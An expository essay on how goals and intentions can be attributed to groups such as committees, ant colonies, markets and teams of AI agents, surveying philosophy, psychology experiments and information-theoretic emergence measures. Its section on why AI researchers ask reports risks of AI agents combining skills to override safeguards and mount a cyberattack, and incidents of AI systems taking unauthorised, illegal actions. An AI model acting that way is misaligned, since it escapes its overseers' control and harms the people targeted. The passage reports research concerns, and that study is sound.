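# Attributing goals and intentions to groups and networks

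## What it means to say that a group or network has a goal

People often speak of groups as if they were single actors. A newspaper reports that a government wants a trade deal, a biologist writes that an ant colony defends its food supply, and an engineer says that a set of AI programs is trying to finish a job. Philosophers discuss such sentences under the headings of collective intentionality and group agency, and after some forty years they still disagree about what would make one of them true. One difficulty is that a group's goal need not belong to any member, so someone who interviews the members one at a time may miss it. It is just as easy to attribute a goal to a group that has none, because a crowd of people, insects or programs can produce an orderly result that nobody was aiming at.

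Here are four examples of groups and networks. A hospital committee has to pick a site for a new clinic. A colony of leaf-cutter ants feeds cut leaves to a fungus and protects it from parasites. Buyers and sellers in a fish market haggle until the day's catch is sold. Several AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and take actions such as running code, work on one piece of software and message each other about it.

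### Goal, intention, function and purpose

People use the word "goal" for several different things in cases like these, and each needs different evidence. In the strict sense, a goal is an outcome that a system directs its behaviour towards, so that it would act differently if different actions led to that outcome. If rain washes out the ants' trail and they bring the leaves in by another, that is some evidence that supplying the fungus is a goal. It would be evidence against this if they kept following a trail that no longer led anywhere.

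An intention requires more than a goal does, because it is a commitment to a course of action that guides later planning. Once the hospital committee has voted for a riverside site, it stops comparing sites, starts hiring surveyors, and rejects new proposals that conflict with the decision. Ants can keep a fungus alive without any such commitment, but they may still have goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that beings incapable of intentional action still seem capable of genuine agency.

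The function of a thing is the effect that explains why it exists or persists. For a trait of a living creature, on the standard account, this is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Goal and function are often the same, but *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses a case where they differ. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the surrounding light roughly constant, while its function is to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but keeps Wright's distinction. An experimenter can check the goal with artificial lamps, since the plankton should move in response to the light whether or not this benefits them.

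Finally, a system's designed purpose is found in the intentions or documents of whoever set it up. The hospital committee's charter may state that it exists to shorten waiting times, while its votes steadily favour sites near the senior consultants' homes and the management keeps it going because it spreads the blame for unpopular decisions. The committee's purpose, goal and function are then three different outcomes, and the charter reveals only the first. Similarly, the developer's instruction to the AI agents to finish the software states a purpose, but it is weak evidence of the outcome their joint behaviour tends towards.

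The fish market is harder to classify. Each day the price moves until the catch sells out, although buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and perhaps nobody cares whether the market as a whole clears. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed in 1977 that a goal-directed system shows plasticity (it can reach the end state by different paths and from different starting points) and persistence (it compensates for disturbances). The market seems to show both, but so does a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever one drops it. Nagel added a condition to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law, but Okasha thinks that no version of the approach has managed to exclude the marble while also singling out one goal and allowing for goals that the system fails to reach. A regular outcome is therefore little more than a reason to look further.

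### What the members must share

Most philosophers who write about group action start from pairs of cases that look alike from outside. In John Searle's example, visitors in a park all run to the same shelter at once, in one version because a storm breaks and in the other as part of a dance. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, describe the usual way to explain the difference, which is to find some special state of the participants, a "shared" or "collective" intention, that causes what the dancers do and is missing in the storm case. The best-known accounts differ over what this state is.

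For Searle, a shared intention is an attitude of its own kind. The dancers have we-intentions, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises his view as holding that no combination of individual intentions and beliefs about one another adds up to a we-intention. Michael Bratman thinks that ordinary individual intentions can be enough. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that the two of them paint it, and each means this to happen partly through the other's intention. Their plans also have to mesh, so one cannot plan to paint the house red while the other plans to paint it blue. These interlocking intentions coordinate the friends' planning and give them a framework for bargaining, without any group mind. Since 1997 Bratman has presented this structure as sufficient for shared intention and has left open that something else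 could play the same role.

Margaret Gilbert emphasizes obligation. She argues that two people who walk together have entered a joint commitment, which makes them a plural subject distinct from the individuals. In her view, a walker who leaves without a word has wronged the other, whatever either of them privately wanted.

The hospital committee can satisfy any of these accounts. The ants presumably satisfy none, and the people in the fish market have intentions only about their own purchases and sales. For the AI agents, we have to ask whether each one keeps a plan for the joint work, whether it treats the other agents' plans as constraints on its own, and whether it holds itself and the others to anything like an agreement. The answers are all evidence about members. Such evidence suits the examples, which come from small groups of adults who know about each other, but it offers little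 help with a goal that no member has.

### Agency in the group itself

Another tradition places the requirements on the group. Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and decision-making rules, that combines individuals' acts and intentions into a corporate decision. Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) developed the idea most systematically. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their three conditions, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for any kind of agency. An agent must have representational states (beliefs about how things are), motivational states (desires or preferences about how things should be), and a capacity to process both and act on them. Groups that can meet these conditions include companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities.

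The conditions are easier to meet than they may seem, and they do not require an inner life. Pettit illustrates them with a robot that scans a table top for glasses, cups and bottles and sets upright any that lie on their side, adjusting to each object's size, shape, distance and direction. The robot's readings of the table play the role of beliefs, its standing tendency to right fallen objects plays the role of a desire, and its wheels, grippers and levers let it act.

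The survey reports that the hospital committee has accepted can serve as its representational states, its resolutions as its motivational states, and its staff and budget as its means of acting. The accepted reports and resolutions can differ from what the members think, and List and Pettit's voting paradox shows how majority votes on connected questions can force such a difference. Yet the account posits no extra substance. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List maintains that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states to groups, but that group agency still rests on "individualistic" foundations.

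The fish market meets these conditions poorly. Its prices are perhaps representational, since they respond to supply and demand, but it is hard to find any part of the market that encodes how things should turn out. An ant colony is harder to judge. Its scent trails carry information about where food is, and its preferences, if it has any, are spread across thousands of insects. The AI agents might have better candidates for representational and motivational states than either, because they share a log and a task list that an investigator can open. But a file called "objectives" is a motivational state of the group only if changing its contents would change the agents' behaviour.

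Manuel Velasquez makes the most persistent objection, arguing that actions always originate in a corporation's members. The corporation carries out their intentions, though he grants that it also shapes them. In later work he adds that only a conscious mind literally has intentions, and that people ascribe them to groups in an "as if" sense, either by analogy or because a legal system's rules treat the group that way. List replies, in effect, that our theories of firms, courts and states represent them as goal-directed agents, and that we could not otherwise make sense of what they do. The disagreement is partly about consciousness. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness will deny that a company has them, however well it fits the three conditions and whatever the record of its decisions shows.

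### Goals without shared intentions

Butterfill and Sinigaglia want an account that does not depend on what goes on inside the members. They start from a distinction in grammar. "The tiny leaves fell from the tree" has a distributive reading, because it is true if each leaf fell. "The tiny leaves blocked the drain" has a collective reading, because the leaves blocked it together and no one leaf did. They argue that the same distinction applies to goals. If someone maliciously drops one cigarette butt a day into a drain, counting on them to pile up, the actions collectively have the goal of blocking the drain, even though no single action would block it.

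On this account, an action has a goal when some state, structure or situation coordinates the agent's actions in a way that would normally help a particular outcome to occur. An intention can do this, and so can a habit or a biological function. Several agents' actions have a collective goal when some state, structure or situation coordinates all of those actions in this way. In ants and honeybees, scent marks and other signals may coordinate the actions.

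Their clearest example involves two pairs of hunters. The first two come from villages on opposite sides of a mountain and have never heard of each other. Both track the same bear and shoot it at the same moment, and the two wounds together kill it, though neither would have alone. The second two are friends from a city who wait in a tree and shoot the bear with the same result. All four hunters want the bear dead, but only the friends' shots have its death as a collective goal, because only the friends coordinated. People can therefore want the same outcome and bring it about through their combined actions without having it as a collective goal.

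The account appeals to people who study colonies or software because it lets them identify what a group is doing before they know how the group does it. Biologists, for example, largely worked out what fungus-growing ants are doing before they understood how, and such discoveries often guide the search for the mechanism. On this account, intentional joint action is a special case in which the agents act because they have reasons to bring about the outcome as a collective goal.

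This looser idea of a goal is easy to satisfy. Coordination that normally helps bring about one outcome also helps bring about its by-products. For example, the trails that bring leaves to the fungus also help the ants strip the nearest tree. Read literally, the looser idea also covers the price in the fish market, which coordinates everyone's actions in a way that normally helps the catch sell out. To tell a goal from a by-product, one has to go back to the stricter idea and ask what the ants would do if stripping the tree no longer fed the fungus.

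Butterfill and Sinigaglia call their proposal theoretically modest and do not claim that it is the correct account of acting together. They report that whenever they present their examples, someone in the audience disagrees about almost every one. They propose to settle the matter by studying mechanisms. If cooperation or commitment turns out to depend on the same processes as collective goals, they think the definition should include it. In a 2017 experimental study, della Gatta and colleagues concluded that motor representations can give people's actions a collective goal. This gives the proposal some support, but Butterfill and Sinigaglia do not think it decides the question.

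### A fact about the system or a useful description

These disputes rest on a more general one about what it means to attribute a goal to anything. Daniel Dennett's answer starts from how we predict behaviour. We can predict what some things will do from their physical make-up, and what others, such as computers, will do from what they were designed to do, which he calls taking the design stance. We can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. According to Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system on this view if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. The definition doesn't require a brain or a single body, so a committee or a colony can qualify.

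The predictions need not be precise. Dennett remarks that assuming a chess opponent is rational usually rules out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves. A player must still guess among the rest, but without the assumption would have to guess among all of them.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a "mild realism", on which a successful prediction of this sort can reveal a fact about the system. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, so that five black squares appear. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of misprinted dots takes far fewer, but as random errors are added, the list grows until the rule saves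 nothing and the pattern is gone. In the case of the ants, the long description would record every step of every insect. "They are feeding the fungus", plus a list of exceptions, is shorter, and if it reproduces most of what the ants do, it captures a pattern that existed before any biologist observed it.

This makes Dennett less of a realist about beliefs than Jerry Fodor, but more of one than Richard Rorty or Paul Churchland. Fodor holds that real beliefs must be structures in the brain. Rorty locates the pattern in the observer, and Churchland denies that beliefs exist. Dennett once called his view "instrumentalism", which treats beliefs as mere tools of prediction, but according to Stich's *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Dennett later considered the word a tactical error.

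The best argument that attributing a goal can state a fact is that such attributions sometimes fail for an identifiable reason. Okasha gives the example of an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasitic worm. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, as the parasite needs. Most of the ant's traits serve its survival and reproduction, but this behaviour works against them. A biologist who treats the infected ant as one agent with one aim will not understand its behaviour. The same assumption works for healthy ants because their traits have evolved to serve a single end. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and it is a real property that some organisms have and others partly lack. The intentional stance would presumably fail in the same way for a committee that has split into two factions.

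The best argument on the other side is that the intentional stance succeeds too easily. It works even on a thermostat, which one can describe as wanting the room at twenty degrees and believing that it is colder. Okasha also cites psychological studies which suggest that people, from an early age, see intention and purpose where there is none. The processes that scientists have called goal-directed may therefore have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke in us. Jonathan Bennett, who is sympathetic to Dennett, offers a repair in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He argues that talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this test because a single mechanical explanation covers everything it does. An ant colony that repairs trails, moves leaves and fights off parasites is more likely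 to pass.

Research on the *Portia* spider casts doubt on whether it plans, but not on whether it has a goal. The spider takes long detours to reach its prey and loses sight of it on the way. Butterfill and Sinigaglia cite experiments in which it used information about routes that was no longer available in its surroundings, and they see a hint of inner representation. Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, reports that the spider does no planning and steers by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. The two accounts conflict about what happens inside the animal, but neither gives any reason to doubt that the detours serve to reach the prey.

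One may still ask whether a system that behaves in every way as if it had intentions really has them. Okasha points out that no experiment could answer this, because the question assumes that the behaviour is the same either way. Research can establish whether the short description exists, whether it holds up in new situations, and whether some inner state represents the outcome and helps to produce the behaviour. Okasha thinks such an inner state is the most promising basis for calling goal-directedness an objective feature of the world. In a group, that state might be a resolution in the minutes or an entry in a shared file, which is easier to locate than a belief in a brain.

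### Why AI researchers ask

AI researchers came to the question because they worried that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that no individual system has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) describe this possibility in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* and cite earlier statements of it by Drexler (2019) and by Hammond and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Jørgensen and colleagues give two examples of harm from AI agents. Competitive pressure may lead individually rational agents to exhaust a resource they all depend on, and agents may combine individually harmless skills to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Exhausting the resource may be nobody's goal, not even the group's, and different incentives might prevent it. But if the attack is a goal of the group, blocking one route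 may only lead the agents to try another.

A system can have a goal that its parts lack. An actor-critic system, a standard design in machine learning, consists of a critic, which learns to predict how much reward an action will bring, and an actor, which picks the actions that the critic rates highly. The critic's objective is accurate prediction and the actor's is a high rating, yet together they behave as though their objective were the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as a collective agent when assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. This is close to applying Dennett's stance to groups, and they define the idea formally using causal models.

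*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, names four ways AI might pass from human-level ability to superintelligence, which roughly means a system more capable than large organisations of people. One is through a large collective of AI agents. The report stresses how uncertain all such forecasts are. But if superintelligence did arise that way, knowing the goals of each agent might not be enough to know the goals of the whole.

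Fourie asks who is accountable for the result. The law allows a corporation to own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, even though philosophers have not agreed on whether corporations have minds. No such arrangement exists for AI systems. Fourie discusses recent security incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised and in some cases illegal actions, and nobody has attributed those actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests.

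## Fixing the system, the candidate goal and the rival explanations

Suppose every stall in the fish market raises its cod price in the same week, and a customer complains that the sellers are trying to squeeze her. Before anyone can check this, she has to say which sellers she means, over which weeks, and what exactly she thinks they want to achieve. People usually leave these things vague, so almost any evidence can be made to fit the claim.

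### What to write down first

An investigator would begin with a list of members. The stallholders belong on it, but the wholesaler who supplies them all and the electronic board that displays the prices are less clear cases. The list also needs dates, because a stall may change hands and a goal the sellers had in spring may be gone by autumn. Fixing the dates in advance keeps the investigator from picking the one week that happens to fit the candidate goal.

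The next step is to specify what the group can affect. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as things that, at a minimum, respond to their past observations and act to influence future ones.

If the sellers could not have changed an outcome, it is not evidence about their goals. They control their asking prices and how much fish they hold back on ice, but not whether the boats leave harbour.

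The candidate goal needs a stated level of detail. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The crouching fits the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse no better than the hypothesis that it is after a bird. The obvious remedy is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. A useful statement of a goal therefore has to imply something about how the system would behave in situations that have not come up yet.

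"The sellers want to do well" implies almost nothing of this kind. "The sellers want cod at exactly 14 euros a kilo" is too specific, because it fails if they settle for 13.50, even though the customer was more or less right. A better candidate is that the sellers aim to keep cod more expensive than it would be if each stall set its own price independently. This implies, for instance, that they would put pressure on a new stall that sold cod cheaply.

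The vague goal has a mathematical version. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and if it gives every outcome the same number, any behaviour counts as the best possible. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing something as an agent with such a utility function never yields a false prediction, but only because it yields no real predictions. They call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently in at least two settings. Even then, more than one goal will normally fit the same behaviour.

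### How moving the boundary changes the answer

The choice of members can decide the result. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a general argument for this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions for agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can judge each condition only after making a further choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

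Suppose several AI agents are working on a piece of software, and a simple program called a scheduler checks every few minutes whether each agent is still running. One agent crashes halfway through its task, the scheduler starts a new agent to finish the work, and the software gets completed. The log of these events is the same whether or not the scheduler counts as part of the group, but the interpretation changes. If the scheduler is part of the group, the group replaced a lost member and finished the job, which is some evidence that finishing was its goal. Otherwise, the group did nothing about the loss, and something in its surroundings repaired the damage.

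We can choose where to draw the boundary of a single agent too. Abel and colleagues use an example from the physicist Niels Bohr: a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. In a learning program, one can count the random-number generator as part of the agent or leave it out. The problem is presumably worse for groups, because they have no skin or casing to suggest a default boundary.

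The other three conditions raise similar problems. A wall that collapses under a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its own fall, but in a causal model, whether it counts as the source depends on which variables the modeller included. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to twenty degrees can be described as having that as its goal. A program that always gives the same output for the same input counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if its rule has to change.

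Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. They also say the choice of frame is arbitrary, which I think readers can easily take too far.

Once the investigator has decided whether the scheduler is inside the system, it is a matter of fact whether the group replaced its lost member. Some frames also predict better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing among them by how well they predict. As a precaution, the investigator can work out the answer under two or three plausible boundaries. If the goal shows up under only one, the report should name that boundary.

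Some disagreements about groups may arise because people draw the system's boundary in different places. The forum post *a phylogeny of agents* applies this idea to ant colonies, companies and financial markets, and notes that a market can look like collective intelligence or algorithmic chaos depending on the viewpoint. Two people arguing about whether a market "wants" something could first check whether they are including the same things in "the market".

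### Five explanations of the same behaviour

Even with the system and the goal fixed, the customer's hypothesis has rivals. At least five explanations would account for the rise in the price of cod, and only one of them attributes a goal to the sellers as a group.

| Explanation | What happened in the market | An observation that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause | A storm kept the boats in harbour and made cod scarce. | Sellers in other ports that the storm reached, who have no contact with this market, raise their prices too. Prices fall when the boats go out again. |
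| Members' separate goals | Each seller saw customers paying more at the next stall and raised the price to earn more. | A seller whose own costs or customers change will change price alone. Nobody gives up a profitable sale to keep the general price high. |
| One leader's goal | The wholesaler told the stalls what to charge. | Prices follow when the wholesaler has a change of mind or leaves, although nothing else has changed for the sellers. |
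| A designer's goal | The council wanted money for repairs and gave every stall a till that enforces a minimum price. | The tills keep to their rule even when it drives customers away and the repair fund shrinks. Prices change when someone rewrites the rule. |
| A goal of the group | The sellers work together to keep cod dear. | When one seller drops out or a new stall undercuts them, the others make up for it at some cost to themselves. If one method fails, they turn to another. |

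Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, the storm may have started the rise and an agreement may have kept it going. In that case, the week after the boats return is the most informative.

Separate goals are probably the hardest to tell from a group goal. Sellers who have never agreed on anything may still keep their prices high, because each expects that a cut would start a price war. They may even punish a stall that undercuts them, each to protect its own future profits. From outside, this looks very much like a cartel. It would help to find a seller who bore a cost to maintain the common price when the others could not have noticed or retaliated. Such cases are rare, though, and an unusually loyal seller might explain one or two of them.

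A group's apparent goal may instead be its leader's. If prices collapse when the wholesaler leaves, that suggests the goal was the wholesaler's. But if the sellers promptly choose a successor who issues the same instructions, the wholesaler may have been carrying out the group's goal. The absence of a leader proves little either way, since Jørgensen and colleagues count an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish avoiding a predator among the groups that people naturally treat as one agent. Online, the question is often whether one person is behind many accounts that push the same slogan.

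The council's plans for the tills, like the hospital committee's charter, do not determine what the tills are directed towards. Tugby describes a tradition in the philosophy of science, the system-property theory, which holds that a system's goals depend on how it is organised now. On that theory, a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a goal. A system that came about by accident could be goal-directed, and a weapon could be organised so that it homes in on innocent people, whatever its designer intended.

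### Why first impressions are weak evidence

Experiments give good reason to put little weight on the opinion people usually form about what a group wants after watching it for a few minutes.

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed three groups of undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard cutouts slightly between exposures.

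They asked the first group, 34 students, to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others saw living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men and a girl.

The second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Their answers agreed closely. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, and half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. The third group, 44 students, saw the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whose executioner had come to kill him. In another, a husband and wife argued over a child.

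Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movements produce which interpretations. They say that they did not aim to test whether people are accurate, and the experiment did not test this. The people who pushed the cardboard around had a real purpose, but the viewers' stories attributed it to the shapes. In the terms of the table, the viewers mistook a designer's goal for the goals of the things on the screen, and agreeing with one another did not prevent the mistake.

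The review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* also notes that free descriptions, like those the students gave, cannot separate what people see automatically from what they work out afterwards. The students may have seen a fight at once, or they may have seen moving shapes and then chosen the easiest way to describe them. Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" and "chases" in their summary of the film, because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated. Such a description is a convenient summary, but it would not help anyone predict what the cardboard shapes would do without the experimenters there to move them.

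In *The perceived intentionality of groups* (1999), Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres repeated the experiment with groups of shapes as well as single ones. When the shapes moved in the right way, viewers described a whole group as though it were one character with its own aims. Vision scientists have since found a simpler case, the wolfpack effect. Arrow-like shapes move at random but always point at one moving target, and observers get a vivid impression that the pack is hunting it. This impression comes entirely from the way the shapes face, since it disappears when they point ninety degrees away from the target.

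The experiments in *Collective directional movement and the perception of social cohesion* show that just reading about a group moving in one direction can affect how cohesive people think it is. The researchers distinguish a shared goal from a common fate. Passengers on a delayed train, for example, have a common fate but need not be pursuing anything together. The researchers think that seeing a shared goal probably takes more complex inferences than seeing a common fate.

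In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) used two experiments to test whether people who talk about what a company wants are only using shorthand for its managers or staff. In the first, 116 students and faculty members at Yale read short stories about groups. In one story, some members of a community association want punk at an event and cannot stand classical music, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. Some readers had to say whether the association preferred classic rock, and others whether any member or each member did.

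Across stories of this kind, readers tended to agree that the group had the preference or knowledge, but agreed much less that any member had it. In another story, all the members of an organisation that fights the death penalty also form a history society, which no one else belongs to. In stories like this one, readers credited the members with an attitude that they did not credit to the group. So ordinary talk about groups is not always shorthand for talk about their members.

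In the second experiment, nineteen people lay in a brain scanner and read statements about a person, a company or neither. One statement was that United Food Corp. was sure that rutabaga production was going down. In other versions, a man called George Hailwood was sure of it, or statistics showed it. Jenkins and colleagues looked at three brain regions that are usually active when people think about other minds. All three responded more to the person and the company than to the statistics, and their responses to the person and the company did not differ significantly. The same was true when participants had to predict what the man or the company would do, and the text they read had no words like "believes" or "wants".

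The study had only nineteen participants, and its failure to find a difference does not prove that there is none. Jenkins and colleagues also concede that the readers may have been thinking of individual employees. If people do think about companies in much the way they think about persons, that would explain why group goals come to mind so easily. But the attributions could still be false, as they were when the students described the triangle as a bully.

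*The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (Waytz and Young, 2012) reports that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its members. An observer who sees the fish market as a single schemer may therefore stop considering the sellers' separate reasons, which provide one of the strongest rival explanations. Moral judgment also interferes with attributions of intention. Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that whether a side effect is good or bad influences whether people think someone brought it about intentionally. Later experiments found a similar influence on judgments about groups, so a customer who pays more for her cod is not well placed to judge whether anyone intended the increase.

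### From a useful effect to a purpose

People also infer a group's goal from who benefits. Suppose workers from two regions quarrel constantly, the quarrels stop them from bargaining together, and their employers pay lower wages as a result. An observer might conclude from this alone that the quarrels exist because they serve the employers. Social scientists call this a functional explanation, since it explains a practice by its effects.

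The political theorist Jon Elster attacked such explanations in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982). He argued that a functional explanation of a practice must satisfy five conditions. The practice must have the effect, and the effect must benefit some group. The people who carry on the practice must not intend the effect, and the group that benefits must not recognise how the practice produces it. Finally, the effect must help to sustain the practice through a causal chain that runs through that group. Elster complained that social scientists often show that a practice is useful to someone and then assume the last condition. In biology, natural selection can supply the chain, because useful traits help their bearers to reproduce. He saw no equally general process in society, so a social scientist would have to find the chain in each case.

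G. A. Cohen, who had defended functional explanation in his 1978 book on Marx's theory of history, replied that this asks for too much. He agreed that some mechanism must exist, but thought we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. The evidence would come from comparing cases. If practices of a certain type regularly arise where they would have a certain effect, and don't arise where they wouldn't, we have reason to think that their tendency to have that effect explains why they arise. He argued that naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals have certain features because those features are useful, even though they could not say how usefulness led animals to have them.

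Elster answered that such a regularity may have another source. For example, an economic slump might make workers quarrel as they compete for scarce jobs, and might also make employers especially keen to hold wages down. The quarrels would then appear just when they were most useful to the employers, but their usefulness would not explain them. This is the common-cause explanation from the table.

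Cohen seems right that a functional explanation can be justified without knowing the mechanism, as the fungus-growing ants show. But his method needs many comparable cases, including some in which the slump occurs without the benefit or the benefit without the slump. An investigator studying only one company, or one set of AI agents, will rarely have such cases, and then Elster's demand for a mechanism is the safer rule. Even a successful functional explanation establishes only a function, so dividing the workers need not have been anybody's goal.

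### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, wanted to do without stated purposes altogether and held that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought that a system's behavior is a better starting point than anyone's good intentions, and that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. His dictum is useful for questioning official descriptions. For example, if a complaints office has lost most of the letters it received over the past twenty years, a visitor learns more about the office from that record than from its stated purpose.

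In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the dictum in a post called *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. He argued that, taken literally, it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide. He objected to people who use the slogan to suggest that institutions want their worst results. Defenders replied that nobody should take it so literally. They read it as advice to be suspicious when a system keeps producing a bad result and the people in charge know about it but change nothing.

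The two examples cause different problems for the dictum. The hospital has a goal that it often fails to reach, a problem philosophers have discussed for decades. Tugby mentions machines that keep overshooting their target and never recover. Such a machine may still be aiming at the target, so a record of what it does can leave out its goal. The buses' carbon dioxide is a by-product, like the ants' stripped tree, even though the buses emit it far more reliably than they arrive on time.

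The defenders' version is more reasonable, but inaction is ambiguous. People in charge may leave a bad result alone because they want it, because every remedy they know of would be worse, or because each of them is waiting for someone else to act. In the last case, their separate goals explain the result without a group goal.

As with the ants, we can ask what a group would do if it could achieve its supposed goal without producing the effect. Offered a drug that cured every patient, the hospital would presumably use it, although it would then no longer be curing two-thirds of them. If the city bought electric buses, nobody would run diesel engines in the depot to make up for the lost emissions. The answer can also be unflattering. The hospital committee that keeps choosing sites near the senior consultants' homes could be offered a site across town that would shorten waiting times at no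 extra cost. If it turned down that site and several others like it, it would be hard to believe that its goal was shorter waiting times.

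## Testing whether the parts form one system

The fish sellers may be working together, or they may be a dozen separate businesses that share a hall, and a list of members doesn't show which. Before asking what a group's goal is, an investigator can ask whether the state of the whole group helps predict what comes next in a way that the members' separate states do not. Information theory offers ways to measure this, but the result is easy to over-interpret, because a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to have a goal.

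### Information that members carry only together

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. An unseen fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, the amount removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y.

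Suppose two stalls change their prices every day, up or down equally often. If they always move in the same direction, each stall's move is enough to predict the other's, and the mutual information is one bit. If they move in the same direction nine times out of ten, it is about half a bit, and if their moves are unrelated, it is zero. The figure does not show whether one stall copies the other or both follow the wholesaler.

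*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of information that two sources can carry about a third thing: unique information, which only one source has; redundant information, which each source has by itself; and synergistic information, which the sources have only jointly. Two sellers who have read the same weather forecast have redundant information about tomorrow's catch. The results of two fair coin tosses carry synergistic information about whether the coins match, because neither result alone helps answer the question, but both together settle it.

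These categories are harder to measure than to define. With two sources there are four unknown quantities but only three equations, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. They have proposed several that conflict. A common one sets redundancy equal to the information in the less informative source. Suppose an alarm sounds only when two independent switches are both on, and each switch is on half the time. Together the switches carry 0.81 bits of information about the alarm. Under the common definition, 0.5 bits of this are synergistic, but under another method that Riedl and Rosas describe, only 0.31 bits are. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no definition is best for every purpose.

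### A score for the whole group

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, developed the theory behind a test that avoids this choice. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the test to groups of AI agents. One first picks some overall state of the group, V, such as its average price or its total output. The score is the information that V carries about its own future, minus the sum of what each member's state carries about that future:

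score = I(V now; V next) − [I(member 1 now; V next) + I(member 2 now; V next) + …]

Suppose there are many pairs of agents, and each agent shows a 0 or a 1 in every round. The digits are random, except that half the pairs always match and the other half always differ. Let V be whether a pair's two digits match, which mathematicians call the pair's parity. Knowing V in one round removes the full bit of uncertainty about V in the next, while knowing only one agent's digit removes none. The score is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

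This behaviour doesn't require a goal. The first agent could be a machine that tosses a coin, and a wire could set the second agent's digit to repeat whatever relation held between the two digits in the previous round. If someone reversed one digit by hand, the pair would keep to the new relation, because it doesn't correct itself towards any outcome.

Imagine pairs in which both agents hold the same digit and never change it, with half the pairs holding 0 and half holding 1. V is the shared digit. Its current value predicts its future value perfectly, which is worth one bit, but each agent's digit predicts that value equally well, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Each additional member who agrees lowers the score by another bit. If all nine members of the hospital committee backed the same one of two sites month after month, the committee would score 1 − 9 = −8 bits, even though few groups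 have a clearer goal. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative score as inconclusive.

A positive score can mislead too. Suppose two agents in different cities each pick a digit at random once, keep it, and never have any contact. Whether their digits match never changes, and neither digit alone reveals it, so the score is again 1 bit. If we choose the first agent's digit as V instead, the score falls to zero. Riedl and Rosas seem to have such cases in mind when they warn that if the members' terms sum to zero, a positive score may reflect the choice of overall state rather than synergy.

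### Ten language models guess a number

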